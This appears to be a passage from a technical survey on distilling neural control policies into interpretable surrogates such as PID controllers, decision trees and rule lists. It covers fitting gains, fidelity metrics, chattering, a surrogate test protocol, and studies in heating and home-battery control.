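Data recorded under good control are poor for fitting PID gains. When the level barely moves, the last three errors are nearly equal, and when it drifts steadily, they lie on a straight line. On a straight line, $e_t - 2e_{t-1} + e_{t-2}$ is zero, so the data contain no information about $K_d$. For example, with successive errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm, the coefficients $(1.3, -1.4, 0.2)$ and $(2.1, -3.0, 1.0)$ both change the valve opening by 1.3 points, although their derivative gains are 0.2 and 1.0. If the error instead jumps from 0 to 10 cm, the first controller opens the valve by 13 points and the second by 21.

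Félix-Arredondo and colleagues use the term full-rank excitation for the requirement that no weighted combination of the error, its integral and its derivative is zero throughout the data. Faster sampling makes the raw coefficients harder to determine, because consecutive errors become more alike. The remedy is to disturb the process deliberately, for example with setpoint steps of different sizes in a simulator. An engineer could also feed made-up error histories to the network, but its outputs may be meaningless if nothing similar occurred in training.

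Many neural policies have no memory, so the regression has no integral action to recover. The policy $u = 50 + 2e$ gives the coefficients $(2, -2, 0)$, so $K_p = 2$ and $K_i = K_d = 0$. If the inflow rises so that the valve has to stay at 60%, this policy lets the level settle 5 cm too high, and a faithful surrogate will do the same. Adding an integral term would remove the offset, which is sensible in a replacement surrogate, but an explanatory surrogate would then leave out a fault of the policy that operators can see on the level gauge.

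Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, cannot reproduce integral action over unlimited time, however wide it is. A constant error makes the integral term grow without limit, but the LSTM's output is bounded. It can still learn to add up errors over runs as long as those it trained on. If a policy outputs changes in valve position, the integration happens outside the network, where those changes are added up, and the regression will still detect it.

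Saturation also biases the regression. A fully open valve can't open further, so its change in output is zero however large the error is. Such rows pull the coefficients towards zero, and the engineer should leave them out. The surrogate then needs a separate rule for the valve's limits and protection against windup, which is the build-up of the integral while the valve is at its limit. If the level is 30 cm too high for 20 minutes, a PID controller with $k_I = 0.1$ adds 60 points to its integral term. When the level returns to the setpoint, the controller's output is still 110%, so the valve stays fully open and the tank keeps draining.

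One common protection, back-calculation, feeds the difference between the possible and the requested output back into the controller:

$$u_t = k_P e_t + k_I I_t + k_D D_t + \rho \sum_{j<t} \big(\mathrm{sat}(u_j) - u_j\big)\,\Delta$$

Here $I_t$ is the integral of the error, $D_t$ is its rate of change, and $\mathrm{sat}(u_j)$ is the requested output clipped to the valve's limits. A larger $\rho$ brings the controller back from the limit faster. Data without saturation can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because the sum is then always zero. Lawrence and colleagues therefore doubled the higher setpoint in about one run in ten when they trained this gain in their 2020 simulations, to push the controller past its limits. Data for fitting a surrogate also need to include saturation if $\rho$ is to be estimated.

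### Programs built from PID templates

One PID controller may be too simple for a policy that behaves differently in different conditions. In an early attempt to deal with this, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) distilled neural policies into short programs that switch between PID controllers. The method starts from a sketch, a template that fixes the general shape of the program, and fills in the switching conditions, setpoints and gains.

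1. Let the neural policy drive, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. Build a pool of programs that imitate these actions closely, run each one, and start from the program with the highest reward.
3. List programs with a similar structure, tune the numbers in each, and keep the one closest to the neural policy.
4. Run this program, add the situations it reaches to the data, as in DAgger, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

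*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) likewise describes the method as a use of DAgger.

The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The accelerator program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, which measure the engine speed and the car's position across the track. Its target engine speed is 0.44 if the position reading is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The proportional, integral and derivative gains are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases.

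TORCS normally scales the position so that the edges of the track are at −1 and 1, which means the centre-line branch applies only within about a centimetre of the line. The car therefore nearly always aims for 0.40, and the branch could probably be removed. The integral term also has little effect. Verma and colleagues limited its sum to the last five readings, which prevents windup but also stops the term from growing after five steps. For a constant error, it adds about 1% to the proportional term and can't remove a lasting offset.

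The programs completed their laps but performed worse than the neural policies. However, they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred more easily to tracks not used in training. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this simulator can behave differently even with the same random seed, so its results need repeated runs.

### Training the PID controller itself

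An engineer who wants a PID controller can use reinforcement learning to tune one directly. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, using a physical rig at Honeywell where a pump lifts water from a lower tank into an upper one that drains back. The trained policy was a PID controller with four adjustable parameters, the three usual gains and one for windup. It set the desired flow, and a second PID controller with fixed gains drove the pump.

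Only the training used a neural network, the critic. It estimated the Q-function from the recorded data, and the software adjusted the controller's four parameters to raise the estimate. The penalty at each step was $|e| + 0.1(\Delta u)^2$, which increases with both the error and abrupt changes in flow. The controller was not trained in simulation first, but the system could switch to gains known to be stable if the tracking became too poor. Performance levelled off after about ten setpoint changes, or 40 minutes.

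The table compares the result with SIMC, a standard set of tuning rules based on a simple process model, and with Accutune III, Honeywell's automatic tuner. Accumulated error is per centimetre of setpoint change. Maximum sensitivity measures how close the loop is to instability, and lower values are safer.

| Tuning method | Accumulated error | Overshoot | Settling time | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
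| Reinforcement learning (mean of 3 runs) | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s | 1.32 |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s | 1.25 |
| Accutune III | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s | 1.41 |

The learned gains reduced the accumulated error by 18% compared with SIMC, but gave a slightly smaller stability margin. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the three runs come from a set of ten that covered four cost functions, and they used the one Lawrence and colleagues judged best overall. Accutune III also needed only about 10 minutes. The finished controller contains no network, so the plant's existing hardware can run it and an engineer can check its four numbers with the usual methods.

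Using a PID controller may not sacrifice much performance. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues tuned PID controllers for three families of simulated plants, using 650 to 1,300 times the computation of one training run of the learned controller. Adding a recurrent network to these tuned controllers and training the two together improved the control objective by only 1.9% to 3.5%. When training started from generic gains, the combination did worse than the tuned PID controller on both nonlinear families. In the cart-pole comparison of eight methods, two hand-tuned PID controllers had penalties within about 7% of the neural policy's.

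### Networks that set the gains

Fixed gains fail on some processes, such as the stirred tank simulated in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). In the tank, substance A reacts to form the product B, which reacts further to form C. Warming the cooling jacket increases the concentration of B up to about 390 K. Above that, the second reaction consumes B so fast that more heat lowers its concentration, and a controller that keeps adding heat makes the error worse.

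Their policy is a network with three layers of 16 neurons. It takes the latest measurements and setpoints as input and outputs the gains of two PID controllers at every time step. One controller sets the jacket temperature and the other sets the inflow. Both compute changes in output, as in the regression above, because otherwise a new integral gain would rescale the whole accumulated error at once and make the actuator jump. Training took about 10 minutes on a laptop.

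The table shows returns from the preprint, where values closer to zero are better. The fixed PID controller had gains optimised for the training setpoints, and the network without PID had 128 neurons per layer.

| Test | Network setting PID gains | Fixed PID | Network without PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three setpoints, one just outside the training range | −1.33 | −1.77 | −2.08 |
| Setpoint near the maximum concentration | −4.04 | −6.81 | – |
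| Same, after training that included this region | −2.07 | – | – |
| Change in feed concentration | −1.38 | – | −1.76 |

Bloor and colleagues describe the network's advantage over the fixed PID controller in normal operation as marginal. Near the maximum concentration, outside the network's training range, both the fixed controller and the original network became unstable because they kept a large positive gain, so the PID structure alone did not keep the network stable. The network learned to reduce the gain only after further training. The journal version, *Control-informed reinforcement learning for chemical processes* (2025), also presents the design as preserving PID's ability to reject disturbances.

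Operators could read the current gains from a screen, but the rule that chooses them is still a network, with about 900 weights by the author's estimate. The limits on the gains are readable but give little reassurance, because the proportional gain for the concentration may lie anywhere between −5 and 25, and a negative value at an ordinary setpoint would push the temperature the wrong way. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) and *Differentiable Reinforcement Learning for Path Tracking by an Agile Fish-Like Robot* (2026) use the same arrangement, the latter with hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 neurons. An engineer could distill a network like this by recording the gains it chooses, fitting them as functions of the setpoint and temperature, and using the result as a gain schedule. Bloor and colleagues plot the gains over time but don't fit a rule to them.

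### Optimised operation recipes

In batch production, the network can make far fewer decisions. Plants usually run a batch by a recipe, a sequence of instructions such as "feed at this rate until the mass reaches this value", and PID controllers carry out each instruction. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) keeps the recipe's structure and uses a network to choose the numbers. Its recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 numbers, including the slope of the feed ramp, the reactor temperature, two gains for the main temperature controller, and the conditions for moving to the next phase. The network chooses each phase's numbers just before that phase starts, based on the state of the reactor, whereas a controller that set the reactor's three inputs every 30 seconds would make 360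 choices an hour.

In 50 test batches, the learned recipes were on average more than an hour faster than a fixed, manually tuned recipe and never broke a process limit. Networks that controlled the inputs directly did much worse. Of the 288 that Brandner and Lucia trained, only 58 finished every batch within five hours. The one with the fewest violations still broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it visited and was slower than the manual recipe.

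Operators can read all the instructions for a phase before it begins and reject a temperature or feed rate that looks wrong, but they can't see why the network chose those numbers for that batch. It is also unclear whether the plant needs the network, because the comparison doesn't include a fixed recipe with optimised numbers. If one set of 14 numbers saved most of the hour, the plant could use it for every batch without a network.

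## Measuring fidelity and performance loss

Software that fits a tree, a formula or a PID structure usually reports how closely the result matches the neural policy. The figure compares actions on recorded states, one state at a time. It can be excellent for a surrogate that lets a tank overflow, as a small model of the tank shows. (All calculations for this tank are the author's own.)

### A tank with a four-leaf tree

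Let $e$ be the level error in metres, with positive values for too much water. The inflow $d$ and the valve opening $u$ are both fractions of the largest possible outflow. At each step, the level changes in proportion to the difference between them:

$$e' = e + 0.1\,(d - u)$$

The neural policy is $u = 0.5 + 2e$, limited to values between 0 and 1. The surrogate is a decision tree with four leaves.

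| Level error (m) | Neural policy's opening | Tree's opening |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.125 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| −0.125 to 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0 to 0.125 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| above 0.125 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 |

A four-leaf regression tree would learn exactly these openings from errors spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 m.

### Action agreement

Action agreement is the share of $N$ stated states in which the surrogate $f$ takes the same action as the neural policy $\pi$:

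$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the actions are equal and 0 if not. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) traces this definition of fidelity to a 1995 survey of methods for extracting rules from neural networks.

The measure suits discrete actions such as on and off. For a valve that can take any position, it needs a tolerance, and the result depends heavily on that tolerance. Over the range of the data, the tree's valve opening is within 0.05 of the neural policy's for 40% of level errors, within 0.1 for 80%, and within 0.125 for all of them.

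Agreement can also be high just because one action dominates. If a neural policy keeps a pump off in 95% of the logged states, a surrogate that never starts the pump agrees with it 95% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for each action exposes this, but it doesn't show how much a disagreement reduces performance, which was the point of the corridor example for VIPER.

### Mean squared error and R²

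For continuous actions, the usual measures are the mean squared error and $R^2$:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i)-\pi(s_i)\big)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$ is the variance of the neural policy's actions over the same states. A surrogate that matches the policy perfectly has an $R^2$ of 1, one that always outputs the policy's average action has an $R^2$ of 0, and one with a larger error than that has a negative $R^2$.

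For level errors spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 m, the tree's mean squared error is 0.0052 and the variance is 0.0833, so $R^2$ is 0.94. The root-mean-square error is 0.07, or 7 percentage points of valve opening.

When tank levels are spread evenly within 2 cm of the setpoint, the same tree's mean squared error roughly doubles to 0.0112. The variance of the policy's actions falls to 0.0005 there, so $R^2$ becomes −20. With a steady inflow of 0.5, the neural policy keeps the tank in this band almost all the time. $R^2$ therefore means little without a description of the states used to compute it, and it should be reported with the error in units of valve opening.

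### Choosing the states for the comparison

If a surrogate will replace the neural policy, the comparison should include both the states the surrogate reaches and those the neural policy reaches. An evenly spaced grid of states covers unusual ones, but most of its points may be states that never occur.

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogates for Ms. Pac-Man to 36 points on the boundaries between nine actions. Even if a surrogate matched the original policy at all 36 points, that would be weak evidence that it matches the policy in the thousands of states in an ordinary game.

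The engineer must also state which version of the neural policy the surrogate should match. A network that outputs action probabilities can either sample actions from those probabilities or always take the most probable one, and surrogates usually imitate the second version. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) measured both versions of undertrained networks in a grid game where the best possible return is 0.81. Always taking the most probable action earned about 0.47 less than sampling, calculated from the differences the paper reports. A surrogate that perfectly matched the weaker version would have had the same lower return.

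The word "fidelity" has another meaning in some of this literature. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. That test does not measure whether a surrogate's actions match the policy's.

### Return

The return measures closed-loop behavior, but only the parts that the reward covers. Suppose the tank's reward is $-e^2$ at each step, and a run of 100 steps starts 21 cm too high with an inflow of 0.5. The neural policy's return is −0.1225 and the tree's is −0.1264, a loss of about 3% that most engineers would accept. However, the tree is also wearing out the valve, which the reward does not measure.

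Researchers often report the surrogate's return as a percentage of the neural policy's, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do. This works when returns are well above zero. When returns are negative, a worse controller gets a higher percentage. The pendulum formula in the section on symbolic regression scored −165 against the neural policy's −149, which would be reported as 111%.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, avoid the problem by placing each return on a scale from a random controller to the neural policy:

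$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(f) - J(\text{random})}{J(\pi) - J(\text{random})}$$

The formula scores 99% when the lower reference is the motionless pendulum's return of −1,974 instead of a random controller's return. That score is more sensible, but a weak lower reference can make almost any surrogate look good, so the raw returns should appear as well.

### Worst run and constraint violations

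The pendulum formulas showed how an average can hide a few disastrous runs. The worst-case return is the lowest found over a stated set of starting states and disturbances, so it depends on how thoroughly the engineer searches for failures.

The tree fails to control the tank when the inflow is high. At $d = 0.9$, the level under the neural policy rises to 20 cm above the setpoint, where the policy opens the valve to 0.9 and the level stops rising. The tree never opens the valve beyond 0.875, so the level keeps rising by 2.5 mm a step until the tank overflows. The data used to fit the tree included level errors up to 25 cm, and $R^2$ over that range was 0.94. Tests with inflows between 0.2 and 0.8 would not reveal the fault.

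Constraint violations are the steps or runs in which the process breaks a stated limit. The engineer should also record how far the process exceeds the limit and for how long, because one minute at 1 cm over is different from an hour at 20 cm over. A short run can miss violations. If the limit is 30 cm and the run starts at 20 cm with an inflow of 0.9, the level under the tree's control reaches the limit after 40 steps, so a 30-step test would show no violations.

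A controller may also pass every test run by luck. One that breaks a limit in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a violation. Passing 100 runs therefore rules out failure rates well above 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

### Actuator travel and settling point

Actuator travel is the total distance that the valve moves:

$$\text{travel} = \sum_{t} |u_{t+1} - u_t|$$

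In the 100-step run above, the neural policy moves the valve a total of 0.42 of a full stroke, while the tree moves it 22.5 strokes. If each step lasts a minute, the tree will move the valve the equivalent of 360 full strokes a day. Total travel doesn't distinguish a few large movements from many small ones, so it helps to count changes of direction as well.

The settling point is where the process ends up under a constant disturbance. If the process never settles, the engineer records the range of the oscillation.

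| Inflow | Neural policy settles at | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 cm | alternates between two levels 1.25 cm apart, around 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 cm | cycles between about 0 and 2 cm |
| 0.63 | 6.5 cm | cycles between about 10 and 12.5 cm |
| 0.7 | 10 cm | cycles between about 11 and 13 cm |
| 0.9 | 20 cm | rises until the tank overflows |

Raising the inflow from 0.62 to 0.63 moves the neural policy's settling point by half a centimetre and the tree's by about 10 cm. The tree opens the valve to 0.625 for any error between 0 and 12.5 cm, which is enough to drain an inflow of 0.62 but not one of 0.63. At 0.63, the level rises by 0.5 mm a step and takes about 250 steps to reach the next leaf. A 100-step test starting at the setpoint would end with the level about 5 cm above it, closer than under the neural policy.

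### Chattering from constant leaves

The tank can come to rest only if $e' = e$, which requires $u = d$. The tree has four possible openings, so it can hold the level still at only four exact inflows. At any other inflow between 0.125 and 0.875, one leaf raises the level and a neighbouring leaf lowers it, so the level keeps crossing the cut between them.

At an inflow of 0.5 and an error of 1 cm, the tree opens the valve to 0.625, which lowers the level by 1.25 cm. The error is now −0.25 cm, so the tree reduces the opening to 0.375 and the error returns to 1 cm. This repeats indefinitely, with the valve moving by 0.25 at every step. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering and the sustained oscillation a limit cycle.

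At an inflow of 0.6, the cycle lasts ten steps. One step at 0.375 raises the level by 2.25 cm, and nine steps at 0.625 lower it by 0.25 cm each. The average opening is exactly 0.6, the opening at which the neural policy would settle.

More leaves make the movements smaller but don't remove them. A tree with 40 equal leaves still chatters at most inflows, in jumps of 0.025.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a student project, shows the same effect on a simulated inverted pendulum. Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled a network into a decision tree with at most seven levels of tests. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs and matched the network's return of 1,000, but it kept reversing the force on the cart, while the network varied it smoothly. The return did not reflect this difference because every step with the pole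 up earned one point, whatever the force. The paper's claims about stability need more caution, because it puts the pole's oscillation at about ±0.5 radians and the failure threshold at about ±0.21, which would mean that every run should have failed.

Neural networks can also chatter. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) reports excessive jitter from a network that makes on-off decisions, even after a hundredfold increase in the switching penalty. For one group of switches, 48% of the network's decisions lay close to the switching threshold, where a small disturbance can reverse them. An engineer should therefore measure the neural policy's actuator travel before attributing all of the surrogate's travel to the surrogate itself.

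### Ways to reduce chattering

The most direct remedy is to use linear leaves, which let the tank come to rest wherever it does under the neural policy.

If the leaves must stay constant, hysteresis makes switching less frequent by using a different threshold for each direction. Suppose the valve moves to 0.625 only above +2 cm and back to 0.375 only below −2 cm. At an inflow of 0.5, it then typically moves every four steps instead of every step, but the level swings over about 5 cm instead of 1.25 cm. Requiring a condition to hold for a set time before switching has a similar effect, and *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) proves that, for controllers that switch between several modes, this preserves the guarantee that the system reaches its goal.

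The surrogate can also penalise large changes from the last action, as *A tree structure algorithm for optimal control problems with state constraints* (2020) recommends for controls that jump between fixed values. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest a low-pass filter on the tree's output. If a filter moved the tank's valve only a fifth of the way towards the tree's chosen opening at each step, valve travel at an inflow of 0.5 would fall by about 90%. The tank still could not settle, because the filtered opening stays constant only when it equals one of the tree's four outputs. Filters also add delay, which can destabilise a faster process.

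### Why high fidelity can go with a low return

Garrido-Merchán distilled networks into ordered lists of if-then rules for several tasks. On the cart-pole, a list of nine rules matched the network in about 90% of held-out states, but its typical return was only about 210, compared with the network's 490. The rules sensibly pushed the cart towards the side where the pole was tipping, but small errors from their coarse thresholds built up over a long run.

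On the lunar lander, higher fidelity did not indicate better performance. As the thresholds became finer, lists fitted only to the network's own runs agreed with it more often, but the lander kept crashing, with returns between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. When the training data also included states that the lists themselves reached, as in DAgger, the return rose from −201 with the coarsest thresholds to 155 with the finest.

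Squared error also does not distinguish persistent errors from alternating ones. Suppose one surrogate for the tank always opens the valve 0.05 less than the neural policy, while another alternates between opening it 0.05 more and 0.05 less. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 and an $R^2$ of 0.97 over the full range of data. The level settles 2.5 cm too high under the first surrogate, but under the second it stays within about 3 mm of the neural policy's settling point, because each error largely cancels the one before.

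Garrido-Merchán calculates the exact effect of disagreements on the return with a mirror image of the identity behind VIPER's bound:

$$J(\pi) - J(f) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[Q^{f}(s,\pi(s)) - V^{f}(s)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the average covers the states that the neural policy visits, with later visits counting less. $Q^f$ and $V^f$ describe returns under the surrogate, so the bracket is the gain from taking the neural policy's action once and then following the surrogate again. It is zero where the two agree and negative where the surrogate's action was better.

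An agreement rate leaves this value out, so any guarantee based on it must assume the worst. With a disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, the guarantee is

$$|J(\pi)-J(f)| \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In the grid game, a disagreement rate of 5% gave a bound of about 990, but the actual difference in return was 0.073. For the fully trained networks, summing the size of the bracket over the disagreements gave exactly 0.073, because every disagreement favoured the surrogate or made no difference.

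That calculation required a complete model of the game's 16,944 reachable states. An engineer with a simulator can estimate the same quantity by stopping at a state where the controllers disagree and running the simulation twice from there. Both runs use the surrogate, but one takes the neural policy's action first. The difference in return estimates the value of that disagreement.

### Why low fidelity can go with a high return

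At an inflow of 0.6, the neural policy sets the valve opening to 0.6, while the tree switches between 0.625 and 0.375. The tree keeps the level closer to the setpoint, and its average penalty is less than a tenth of the neural policy's. It would therefore be the better controller at this inflow if the valve could tolerate the switching. But someone using the tree to explain the neural policy would miss that policy's 5 cm offset.

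Some tasks also have several good solutions, so a surrogate can disagree with a good policy because it is another good policy. In the 2020 study of state constraints, two ways of calculating the best control gave different controls but similar trajectories.

A surrogate can also correct the neural policy's mistakes. Garrido-Merchán edited the rule lists for the grid game and kept only the edits that increased the return. For the undertrained networks, the edited lists disagreed more with the policy they had imitated (32%, up from 29%) but reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 cases. The edited lists agreed with the original networks in only about 71% of visited states when the networks sampled their actions.

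In a larger key-and-door game, fidelity was a poor predictor of performance in new conditions. The rule list agreed with the network in 91% of held-out states, and trees using relative positions agreed in about 99%, but both earned about as much as the network on the training grid size and two others. Trees using absolute coordinates earned nothing on the other sizes. The inputs partly explain these results, since the rule list could call a hand-written shortest-path routine.

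*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found the same gap between fidelity and performance in ordinary prediction problems. Surrogates with a high $R^2$ against a network's outputs sometimes predicted the real data worse than a simple linear model fitted directly to that data. A network's output can be mostly linear even when its advantage over a linear model comes from the small nonlinear part.

The fidelity a surrogate needs depends on its use. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of an agent and its surroundings to choose which situations to test in a full simulator. It reports that the model reproduced the agent's actions with an $R^2$ of 0.82 in a parking task and 0.64 in a driving task based on camera images. This was sufficient for ranking situations by their risk of failure, but it would not justify using the model to control the car in the parking task.

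### The 2020 evaluation framework

Dahlin and colleagues proposed judging surrogates by four measures together: average return, action agreement, the number of adjustable parameters, and a comparison of returns from many starting states. For the last of these, they start both controllers in the same $m$ states, record the returns $\hat V_\pi$ and $\hat V_f$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\hat V_\pi(s_i)-\hat V_f(s_i)\big)^2}}{\max_i |\hat V_f(s_i)|}$$

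This measure captures the accumulated effect of errors because it uses whole runs. But it squares the differences, so a surrogate that outperforms the neural policy scores as badly as one that underperforms it by the same amount.

The framework was tested on the mountain car task, where the network had 1,419 parameters and an average return of −154. Deeper ordinary trees agreed with the network more often, and from depth 7 they matched or slightly exceeded its return. The error in returns rose slightly with depth, so agreement predicted performance better than this error did. The best soft tree used 190 parameters, about 13% of the network's total, but soft trees deeper than seven levels had more parameters than the network.

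On the cart-pole, the measures were less clearly related to the return. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that their grid included many states that a competent controller never visits. A tree with only three tests earned the maximum return.

On a car-racing game, deep trees and kernel machines, which compare each image with stored examples, drove as well as the network and matched almost all of its actions on the held-out images. Other kernel machines, which matched at most about 60% of its actions, could not drive usefully. A surrogate could score well by remembering the laps, because the car always started at the same point and the held-out images came from the same laps as the training images. The framework also does not measure actuator travel or settling point, and Dahlin and colleagues call for measures that focus more on closed-loop behaviour.

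### A newer benchmark

The benchmark from Kohler and colleagues is much larger, with about 40,000 surrogates for classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The surrogates are linear laws, trees, oblique trees and small networks. To compare their readability, the researchers write each one as a plain Python program without loops or array operations. They measure how long the program takes to compute an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

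Surrogates can rank differently on speed and size. Trees were faster than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but some small networks took up less space than trees. The form with the best balance of readability and return depended on the task. It was a small network on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. None of the surrogates solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

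Kohler and colleagues retested the best surrogate of each kind on 100 new episodes, which is sound practice for plants too. Their use of the interquartile mean to compare imitation methods is less suitable, because it discards the best and worst quarters of the results, and operators installing a single controller need to know about the worst quarter. The benchmark doesn't measure fidelity or actuator travel, and nobody tested whether people found the faster or shorter programs easier to understand.

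### A test protocol

The author suggests the steps below for a surrogate that may run a plant. For an explanatory surrogate, step 2 and the settling points in step 4 matter most.

1. **Set the limits first.** Write down the acceptable loss of return, the process limits, the valve travel per day and the largest acceptable difference in settling point.
2. **Measure fidelity on two sets of states.** Use states that the neural policy visits and states that the surrogate reaches when it acts in a simulator. Report the average and largest errors in units of the action, plus $R^2$. For on-off actions, report agreement for each action.
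3. **Run both controllers under the same conditions.** Use identical starting states, disturbances and sensor noise, and record every performance measure. Look at the worst runs individually.
4. **Vary the disturbances.** Move the inflow through its whole range in small steps, up and down, and hold each value until the level settles or repeats a cycle. In the tank, steps of 0.01 held for 500 steps would reveal both the jump above 0.62 and the overflow above 0.875.
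5. **Change the setpoint.** Include small and large changes in both directions, and some that drive the valve to its limit. Record the overshoot, the settling time and any lasting offset.
6. **Start outside the training data.** Check that the surrogate brings the process back, whether or not it matches the neural policy there. With the level 40 cm too high and an inflow of 0.8, the neural policy lowers it by 2 cm a step and the tree by only 0.75 cm. Include a stuck valve, a faulty sensor and a different simulator time step.
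7. **Search for bad starting states.** Begin with the worst runs so far and try states close to them. This kind of search uncovered the endless orbits of the pendulum formulas.
8. **Test again after every change.** Pruning, filtering and hysteresis all produce a new controller, and its final test should use runs that played no part in choosing it.

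## Losses reported in buildings, power grids and water systems

Researchers have distilled controllers for heating systems, batteries, a wind farm, a power grid, city drains and a submarine's cooling loop. They tested the surrogates in simulators or on recorded data, and none of the studies below reports a surrogate controlling real equipment.

Where a study gives enough figures, one useful summary is the share of the neural policy's improvement that the surrogate keeps. This is the normalised return from the previous section, with a reference controller, such as the rules that the plant already uses, in place of the random one. (The shares and other figures derived from the studies' results are the author's own calculations.)

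### Heating and cooling trees that software can check

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) extracted decision trees for heating and cooling a five-zone, 463 m² building. It simulated the building in EnergyPlus, a US Department of Energy simulator, for one January in Pittsburgh and one in Tucson. The teacher was a planner, not a neural policy. At each step, it tried 1,000 random sequences of thermostat settings on a learned model of the building and applied the first setting of the best sequence.

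This random search made the teacher inconsistent. At one moment of a simulated day, with the weather unchanged, the lowest heating setting, 15 °C, and the highest, 22 °C, each had more than a 10% chance of being chosen. An and colleagues therefore ran the search repeatedly for each state and used the most frequent setting as the label. The resulting trees had 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson.

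Nobody will read 3,291 nodes, but a program can check every leaf. The tests on the path to a leaf fix a range for each measurement, for example a room temperature between 17 and 19 °C. The program uses these ranges to check two rules:

- If the room is too cold, the thermostat setting must be above the current temperature.
- If the room is too warm, the setting must be below the current temperature.

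When a leaf breaks either rule, the program changes the leaf's setting to the middle of the comfort range, which satisfies both rules. The Pittsburgh tree needed no corrections, but 88 leaves in the Tucson tree broke the rule for cold rooms.

The algorithm as printed appears to check only leaves whose whole temperature range lies outside the comfort range. The winter comfort range starts at 20 °C, so a leaf covering 19 to 21 °C would not be checked, even though it handles a room at 19.5 °C. Splitting such leaves at the comfort limits before the check would fix this.

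A third rule requires a comfortable room to stay comfortable. Whether it does depends on the weather and the occupants, so An and colleagues used sampled states to estimate how often the rule holds. The learned model predicted that the room would still be comfortable one step later in 94.6% of cases for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. The researchers argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but that is true only if every state passes. If 5% of steps failed independently, only about 36% of 20-step runs would stay comfortable throughout. Failures probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, and an engineer would need to simulate the full period to find out.

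Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson over the month. CLUE, an earlier controller of the same kind as the teacher, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The trees may have done better because they always chose the same setting in the same state. They were also larger than necessary, since performance levelled off with 100 labelled states and a tree fitted to 100 states has at most 199 nodes.

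### Shallow trees for home batteries and heat pumps

*Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller trees, with only three or seven tests. Its simulated Belgian home had solar panels, a battery, hourly electricity prices and a charge for peak power. The neural policy was a Q-network, which estimates the value of each of five charging and discharging actions and picks the best. The surrogates were trained as soft trees and then converted to ordinary trees.

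The trees learned from all five Q-values rather than only from the chosen action. The method first turns the Q-values into probabilities:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. With $\tau = 0.01$, an action worth 0.01 less than the best is 2.7 times less probable, and one worth 0.05 less is about 150 times less probable. Training brings the tree's probabilities close to these, so it penalises the tree only slightly for confusing two nearly equal actions.

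The trees performed about 20 to 25% better than rule-based controllers and, according to Gokhale and colleagues, nearly as well as the neural policy.

A tree with the same depth everywhere uses as many tests for easy decisions as for hard ones. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) instead added one test at a time, at the leaf whose action probabilities differed most from the neural policy's. Earlier tests stayed fixed, which made training more stable. The neural policy, again a Q-network, chose among five power levels for a simulated heat pump, using the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit.

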